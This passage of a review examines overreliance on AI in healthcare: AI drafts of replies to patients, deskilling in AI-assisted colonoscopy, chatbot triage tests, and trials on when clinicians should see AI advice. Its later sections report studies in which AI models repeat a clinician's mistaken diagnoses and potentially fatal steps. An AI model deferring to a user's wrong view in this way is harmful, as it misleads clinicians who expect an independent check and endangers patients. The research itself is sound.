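The models tended to draft an answer where a clinician would have asked a question first. The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice, because some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies and had a list of themes that included questions about symptoms and medication. Drafts from larger models may also contain more questions. When the researchers trained the small models with examples built around the same themes, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose to 29%.

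Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from this research. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. If the physician had sent the draft, the woman might never have mentioned a possible pregnancy, and a colleague reviewing the exchange later would have seen a sensible answer to her question.

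### Drafts that nobody used

Staff at a large health system in New York City were much less willing to use AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs, which automatically record what people do in a computer system, from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals. Staff could start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Reveals Uptake of AI-powered Messaging in Healthcare Settings*. They started with the draft in 19.4% of cases. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the AI.

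Use is also low outside New York. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that pilots in real clinics generally found low use of drafts and a near-universal need to edit them before sending.

Staff did not use four out of five drafts, which is good evidence that they were not simply doing whatever the software suggested. But the logs don't record errors in the drafts they did use, because nobody checked those drafts against what the patient needed to know.

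A rough calculation shows how many errors could go unnoticed. The New York system received more than 55,000 messages, and 80% of them got no reply. The 19.4% presumably refers to messages that someone answered, in which case staff based about 2,100 replies on drafts. If 5% of those drafts contained a serious error and staff missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, about 70 patients would have received a seriously flawed reply. The logs would not show these errors.

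Staff who choose which drafts to use will probably discard the obviously bad ones. That protects patients, but it also means the remaining errors will tend to be the hardest to see. The New York staff preferred concise drafts with plenty of information, but a draft can have both qualities and still leave out the question a patient most needs to answer.

Even an unused draft may have influenced the reply. A doctor could read a draft that gives a virus as the cause, dislike its tone and type her own message giving the same cause. The log would record that she had started from scratch, just as it would for a doctor who never looked at the draft.

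Replies took a median of 331 seconds when staff started with a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a saving of about 7%. Staff may have used drafts for easier messages, which would have taken less time anyway. They may also have saved some time by checking less carefully, and response times alone can't separate that from faster typing.

### How much editing a draft needs

Dartmouth suggests that correcting a draft may take physicians longer than writing a reply themselves. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but Seegmiller and colleagues used 144,000 of those to train models and tested drafts on only 600 real messages and 100 partly synthetic ones. For the main results, the researchers used a second AI model to compare each draft with a clinician's reply and estimate how much the clinician would have to change. No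 clinicians edited the drafts for these results.

Their score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. Then:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 300 real messages with carefully written replies, the unadapted small models had an average precision of 7% and recall of 26%. That means a clinician would, on average, have had to delete 93% of the draft and write 74% of her reply herself. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 25–26% less editing.

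However, a low score does not mean that a draft is wrong. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians choose different words and give different advice, and many would presumably be happy to send a colleague's reply with few changes. The score therefore probably overstates how much editing they would do. Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth leave measuring the time clinicians actually spend to future research, and say their hospital network does not allow the models to be used on live messages.

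Editing effort is also different from reliance. The score estimates the changes a clinician would need to make to get the reply she would have written, and assumes she makes them all. A clinician with a full inbox may decide that the draft is good enough. Accepting a draft that is merely wordier than she would like does not harm the patient, but accepting one that leaves out the question about pregnancy is overreliance. A tool that scored as inefficient may then seem fast in practice because she has stopped correcting its drafts.

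### When the AI is switched off

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that clinicians need to catch its mistakes. This loss of unaided ability is called deskilling. It can occur even if the AI is always right, because a doctor who rarely has to find an abnormality herself gets less practice at it.

Deskilling can make overreliance look less common. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 cases, and a doctor would get 70 of them right alone. If she keeps her right answer 60% of the time, she gives up 28 right answers and finishes with 58 errors. If her skill fades until she would get only 50 right alone, and she still keeps 60% of those answers, she gives up only 20 but finishes with 70 errors. Her relative self-reliance is still 60% and cases of overreliance have fallen, even though she misdiagnoses more patients.

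The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Adenomas are benign growths that can become cancerous, and researchers usually judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination.

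Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop calculated from these counts is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because this interval treats every colonoscopy as independent, although the same 19 people performed them all.

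A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The centres may have been busier in the later months, or the patients may have been younger. If staff used AI for the patients most likely to have polyps, those left for unaided colonoscopy would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which could have shown whether detection fell anyway.

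Detection rates can depend heavily on why patients have a colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer and in 30% of those with symptoms. At those rates, the share of surveillance patients would have to fall by about 23 percentage points to lower detection by six points. A small shift in the reasons for colonoscopy could not explain the Polish result alone, although several small changes together might.

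If AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have lost a habit rather than an ability. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Someone used to searching less of the image may keep doing so when the AI is off, but might relearn the old habit quickly.

The Polish result also raises a question about earlier trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopy found more adenomas than unaided colonoscopy. Budzyń's team suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that constant exposure to AI may have made the endoscopists in those trials worse at unaided colonoscopy. If so, part of AI's apparent benefit came from a decline in the unaided performance it was compared with.

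### The Japanese study and the argument about it

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists in Japan for three years and found no deskilling. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), they analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI and some without, after matching patients on recorded characteristics. Endoscopists whose earlier detection rate was at least 25% continued to improve when they worked without AI. Those with lower rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the study a reassuring signal.

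Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve through practice alone. A stable detection rate could therefore hide a loss of skill if they would have improved more without AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different objection, suggesting that AI may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial polyps at the expense of advanced ones. Endoscopists working without AI had reported higher rates of high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer (4.6% against 3.0% with AI), and of invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). Missing advanced polyps in this way would be a form of omission error, and a rising adenoma detection rate could conceal it.

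In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers were small. Endoscopists found 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without, and 16 invasive cancers with AI and 31 without. The overall detection rate for advanced growths did not differ significantly (4.1% with AI and 4.7% without). The group also argues that AI mainly helps with small, subtle lesions. Since these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, the group considers unmeasured differences between the patients a more likely explanation for the gap.

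The counts support this reply better than the percentages do. If 72 is 3.0% of one group and 79 is 4.6% of the other, the groups contain about 2,400 and 1,700, or 4,100 in total, well short of the 4,712 colonoscopies. The percentages may instead be shares of the lesions that endoscopists found. AI helps endoscopists find more small polyps, which would lower the share of advanced lesions even if they missed no advanced lesions. If the matching produced two equal groups of patients, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in both groups. The gap in cancers remains, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

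A few boxes around tiny polyps are unlikely to have made endoscopists overlook cancers two centimetres wide, so a difference between the patients is the more plausible explanation. But that explanation also weakens the study's main finding. If matching left one group with nearly twice as many cancers, it may also have left differences that affected the adenoma detection rate, which is the basis for the evidence against deskilling.

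### After the AI is taken away

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether AI had lasting effects by removing it. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This rate is easier to collect than the adenoma detection rate because it does not require laboratory analysis.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
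|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. After AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The 36.3% rate in the last phase came mostly from a change in who performed the colonoscopies rather than a lasting improvement. Three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer in that phase, while two with high detection rates performed more than before. If each had performed the same share as in the first phase, the rate would have been about 30%.

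The trial is too small to rule out moderate deskilling. Among experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI was removed was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That could explain why their results differ, but not the Japanese result, since the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI for three years and showed no decline.

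Trainees could face a greater risk because they may never develop the skill, but the little direct evidence available suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures. With only six people, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this result.

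### What records of real practice can show

Studies of routine work include the months of use and competing tasks that short experiments leave out. But routine records seldom include the correct answer or the clinician's own answer before seeing the AI's output, so overreliance is hard to identify from them.

Researchers in a Melbourne emergency department collected more information than most for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. They kept the transcript of each consultation, the AI's uncorrected note and the final note in the patient's record. Comparing the three can show which errors the AI made and which ones the doctor left in. It can also show omissions, but only of details that someone mentioned aloud, so it misses questions that nobody asked. It also cannot show whether the doctor would have left out the same detail if she had typed the note herself.

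Colonoscopy records list the polyps that endoscopists found but not the ones they missed. A fall in the detection rate therefore doesn't show which patients went home with an adenoma, or whether the endoscopist overlooked it because the AI had not marked it. Some of those patients will develop cancer years later. Okumura's group says that finding out whether AI prevents such cancers will take much longer follow-up and larger studies at several hospitals.

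## Patients who rely on AI advice

Patients who ask a chatbot directly may have nobody else to catch its mistakes, whereas a clinician who edits an AI draft still decides what the patient reads.

Suppose the man with chest pain had asked a chatbot at home instead of going to the emergency department. He writes that his chest has hurt since he moved some furniture. He doesn't mention his swollen calf, because he has no reason to connect it with his chest. The chatbot suggests a strained muscle, so he takes a painkiller and goes to bed.

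The emergency doctor received the same wrong suggestion, but she had seen the calf and knew what it could mean. A patient usually knows much less and so is less able to check an answer. In the melanoma experiment, wrong advice reduced lay people's accuracy most when an LLM explained it. A patient also chooses what to tell the chatbot without knowing which details matter. A nurse or pharmacist may question a doctor's order, but nobody reviews a patient's decision to stay at home.

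Overreliance is also harder to identify in patients than in doctors. Researchers can compare a doctor's AI-assisted diagnosis with her unaided one, but many patients have no diagnosis in mind when they ask. The fairest comparison is with what the patient would have done without the chatbot. The chatbot's answer may have led to the man's death if he would otherwise have phoned a doctor, but it changed nothing if he would have ignored the pain anyway. Patients can also underrely on AI, for example by staying at home when a chatbot correctly tells them to go to hospital.

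### How many people ask

One in four ChatGPT users asks it about health every week, and more than 40 million people do so every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). If one in 10,000 of those daily users had a medical emergency, that would be 4,000 emergencies a day.

Some accounts, including Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), attribute the 40 million to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched that service in January 2026, and it lets people upload medical records and connect wellness apps. The attribution is probably a mistake, because Medical Economics reports that OpenAI said only a limited number of users had access to ChatGPT Health.

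About 70% of these health conversations take place outside clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights, so most people who ask could not have called their usual doctor at that moment. This does not show that people turn to AI because their clinic is closed, since a clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, or 64% of waking hours, assuming people are awake 16 hours a day.

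These figures don't show how many people act on an answer without seeing a clinician. For example, someone who asks what a word in a test result means may have just seen a doctor. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists several low-stakes uses in which chatbots can help, including translating medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment. Mistakes in these uses are less dangerous, partly because a clinician may still correct them.

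### Telling good answers from bad

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, later published in *NEJM AI*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people can judge the quality of a medical answer. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on an online health platform and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer them too. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 written by doctors.

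Researchers divided 300 participants among three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, 96 participants rated answers without knowing who had written them. All ratings except validity are on a scale from 1 to 5:

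| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. There were no statistically significant differences between the kinds of answer in whether participants would follow the advice or seek medical attention.

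Part of the explanation may be that the AI answers were easier to understand. One person asked whether an operation to reduce the size of the lungs would cure air trapped under the skin. In an answer with several technical terms, the doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described how a drain would treat it. GPT-3 wrote only that the operation might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily find GPT-3's answer clearer without noticing that it left out the collapsed lung.

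But an answer could be labelled "low-accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, for example if one called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Some low-accuracy answers may therefore have been as good as some of the doctors', in which case participants were right to rate them similarly.

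The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Participants imagined being the patient and had no symptoms to worry about. Someone who rates an answer four out of five for "would follow the advice" may still call a doctor when the pain is their own. Because GPT-3 is so old, the 44% is little help in estimating how often current chatbots give poor answers. People may be no better at spotting poor answers from newer models, but those models should give fewer of them.

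### Where the conversation failed

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues let people hold their own conversations with an LLM. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked them to act as if they were the patient at home. Each person chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

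When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same LLMs did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The LLM named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when it had the full scenario. Participants included one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than that. The larger drop therefore came after the LLM had named a relevant condition.

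Participants had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The LLMs named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the LLMs' suggestions. Some may have left out a condition because they thought one was enough, but the control group had the same instructions.

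The earlier loss often began with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that participants gave incomplete information at the start of 16. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In another scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers describe this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, which is typical of a bleed around the brain. The first person may not have known that this mattered, and a doctor would have asked. The advice to lie down was still poor, because the first person's symptoms could have meant meningitis.

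Participants did no better with an LLM when deciding how urgently to seek care. About 43% chose the right response, with no significant difference between any LLM group and the control group, and all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The LLMs alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average when given the full scenario, so copying their answers would have helped less with urgency than with naming conditions. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the results for naming conditions, but the LLMs themselves were often wrong about urgency.

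The study cannot separate overreliance from underreliance, because participants gave no answer before they used the LLM. They ignored many good suggestions, but some put too much weight on the LLM's tone. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants who used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming conditions and no better at judging urgency.

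The researchers collected their data in 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms more often or state its main recommendation more clearly. But better medical knowledge alone would not have solved the larger problem, which was that people failed to use what the LLM had already told them.

### Testing ChatGPT Health on emergencies

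In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a newer system, within days of its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes and asked it whether each patient should monitor their condition at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They ran each vignette in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

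In the widely reported result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No patients took part, so this measures the quality of the advice, not how many people would have followed it. For example, someone struggling to breathe may go to hospital whatever a chatbot recommends.

The 52% also comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. It represents 33 of 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. In one version of the asthma case, the patient had low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and poor results on a breathing test. ChatGPT Health noted that she could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

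After a peer reviewer questioned whether so few emergency vignettes could support the main claim, the researchers tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged 17% of emergencies (33 of 192). These rates do not estimate how often it would miss an emergency in practice, because that depends on which emergencies people ask about. The results suggest that it was weaker when a patient was getting worse but did not yet look seriously ill.

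The AI overestimated urgency more often than it underestimated it. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of answers, and in 95% when the vignette contained no test results or other measurements. Most people who ask from home would have no such measurements. A patient who relied on this advice would often see a doctor unnecessarily, which is inconvenient and may be expensive, but is much safer than waiting two days with a severe asthma attack.

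The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that ChatGPT Health's advice can become less stable when someone plays down the symptoms, but provides little evidence that it becomes less cautious. The change in advice, which reports of the study often mention, occurred in borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody had. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the clear-cut cases, playing down the symptoms had no significant effect on under-triage.

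The system's confidence would not have helped patients spot its errors. It averaged 79% for correct recommendations and 76% for incorrect ones, and it did not predict accuracy once the researchers accounted for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that the chatbots gave high confidence for 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

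ChatGPT Health is also meant to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios. In one scenario, the crisis-line alert appeared in all 16 versions that left out test results and in none of the 16 that included them. Alerts appeared in 17% of answers when the person had identified a method, 24% when the person had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive. "Inconsistent" fits these figures better than "inverted relative to clinical risk", the description given by a researcher quoted by Mount Sinai. A worried relative might take a missing alert as reassurance.

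### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI welcomed the research but said that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the company built it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for recommendations based on a single message. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it, regardless of any disclaimer, to decide whether they need care, and that OpenAI's health benchmark includes emergency referrals.

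The format of the test affected the results. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

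The table shows how often each system under-triaged the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on. The first two columns of results use the original prompt. For the last two, the researchers rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient, which the models answered either in their own words or with one letter. Two other LLMs assigned each free-text answer to one of the four triage levels, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

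| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
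| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same models could therefore appear fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how they had to answer. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance. The new results contradicted this, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed their claim.

Format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. Given the same prompt, the six models always recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient when the vignette included measurements, while ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16 answers. The six models were tested only on the basic version of each vignette, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged that version too. It seems to have given this patient worse advice than other models could.

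The case of the asthma patient without measurements is less clear. Every system usually rated this patient below an emergency, and the physician who checked a sample of the retest's answers did not agree that the patient needed the emergency department immediately. If she was right, some of the recorded errors were reasonable advice.

The free-text answers were also more careful than their 50% under-triage rate suggests. Every answer counted as an error still recommended prompt medical care. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient could not test. The LLMs that graded the answers scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions attached to it.

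An answer like this is safe only if the patient follows all of it. Someone might remember "see a doctor today", find no appointment and wait until morning. In the retest, 60% of free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Such answers let patients supply what they left out, but also require them to do more correctly. Participants in the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues could exchange as many messages as they liked, but they chose the right level of care no more often than the control group.

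Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing chatbots in longer conversations with scripted patient replies. This would show whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but not whether a real patient would answer them properly or act on the advice. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. The simulated patients' scores on individual scenarios did not predict which ones real people would find difficult.

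## What reduces overreliance

Switching an AI system off would prevent all overreliance on it, but clinicians would also lose its correct advice. A useful intervention has to help clinicians keep more of their correct answers when the AI is wrong (a higher RSR) without making them reject more of its corrections (a lower RAIR).

Making clinicians warier of AI is not enough, because they may also reject more of its correct advice. Suppose that, in 100 cases, only the AI is right in 20 and only the doctor is right in five. If she accepts the AI's answer in 60% of the first group (her RAIR) and keeps her own in 60% of the second (her RSR), she gains 12 correct diagnoses and loses two. If a warning raises her RSR to 80% but lowers her RAIR to 50%, she gains ten and loses one. This halves the errors caused by overreliance but increases the total number of wrong diagnoses by one.

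### Answering before the AI does

One common proposal is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, and may then look mainly for findings that support it. A clinician who has already weighed the findings should be better able to treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence.

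*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI before and after answering among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI could also compare its answers with the physicians' and comment on where they differed.

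Physicians who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%, and those who committed to their own answers first scored 82%. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. The group that saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient.

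The trial mainly tested how well physicians used good advice, so its results are weaker evidence against committing to an answer first than they seem. The AI alone scored 87%, while physicians scored 75% before they saw its output, so copying the AI more often would have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's output, and average scores can't show which order made physicians better at resisting the mistakes it made on its own.

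Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. All but one of the falls were by a single point on a four-point scale. Physicians who followed the instructions spent an average of 723 seconds on each case when they answered first, 92 seconds more than those who saw the AI's output first.

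Physicians who commit to an answer will still accept corrections. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing a strange, tired feeling and shortness of breath after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the case. After each answer, they either read a prepared GPT-4 response or asked the model their own questions, and could then revise their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

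The researchers randomized the patient's race and sex, not whether physicians answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether committing to an answer first helped. It also used only one case, and much of the gain came from one question. On that question, only 12% of physicians initially chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. The prepared response favoured the emergency department, but when the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. That answer would have reinforced the physicians' mistake, whether or not they had committed to it first.

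A more direct test of resistance to wrong advice had poor results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half committed to an answer before seeing the AI's classification, and half saw the classification first. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but deliberately lowered its accuracy during the study, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

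On the last ten cases, participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict got 52.1% of their final answers right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict first. Yet the first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, so the AI's verdicts must have led them to abandon correct answers. Their confidence in their own answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy may have led people to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

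The last ten recordings were an artificial test, because the AI was always wrong and the researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different sound. Each group also had only 24 people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent overreliance than that it does harm. The CORA study by Chanda and colleagues also supports the conclusion that it is not enough, since all the physicians answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. In the skin-disease study, more physicians appeared deferential when LLM explanations came before their own answer, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

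Asking clinicians for a first answer may still be useful because it lets hospitals calculate RAIR and RSR and gives clinicians practice at reaching a diagnosis themselves. But a clinician who has written down the right answer may not keep it after seeing the AI's.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

Having clinicians commit to an answer first can also make the AI's advice worse if the AI receives their answer along with the case. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it answered first. Instructing the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not always prevent it from repeating those diagnoses.

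*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning a model did before answering. Each configuration analysed the cases first without a clinician's input, then with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps.

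When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, models were on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it too. Some of this gain could have come from copying. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, models were on average 5.4 points less likely to include it, but the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

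The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, and the models repeated an average of 32.1% of those that expert raters considered potentially fatal. The models would probably have suggested some of these steps without seeing the clinician's view. Gemini 3 Pro recommended about the same number of the clinician's harmful steps whether or not it saw that view, but GPT-4o's overlap with them rose by about 34 percentage points when it did.

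An AI that repeats a doctor's diagnosis is less useful as a second opinion when the doctor is wrong. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and an AI that works independently would be right in 20 of those 30. If the AI instead repeats her diagnosis in half of those 20, she loses 10 chances to correct a mistake. The 10 false confirmations may also make her less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

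Lopez and colleagues found two ways to make models less susceptible to misleading input. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading input in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while preserving the benefit of expert input. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps it recommended in more than half of the runs. This reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%.

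A simpler safeguard would be to have the AI save an answer based on the case alone before it receives the clinician's. Software could then show both answers together. This would not make the AI fully independent, because a patient's notes often contain a clinician's opinion, as in the referral note where a clinician attributed a collapsed lung to heart failure. But it would at least prevent the AI from repeating the doctor's latest guess back to her as a second opinion.

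### Traffic lights for AI advice

Hospitals could also show clinicians which outputs deserve more checking. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI, in a 2026 trial reported in a preprint. The physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

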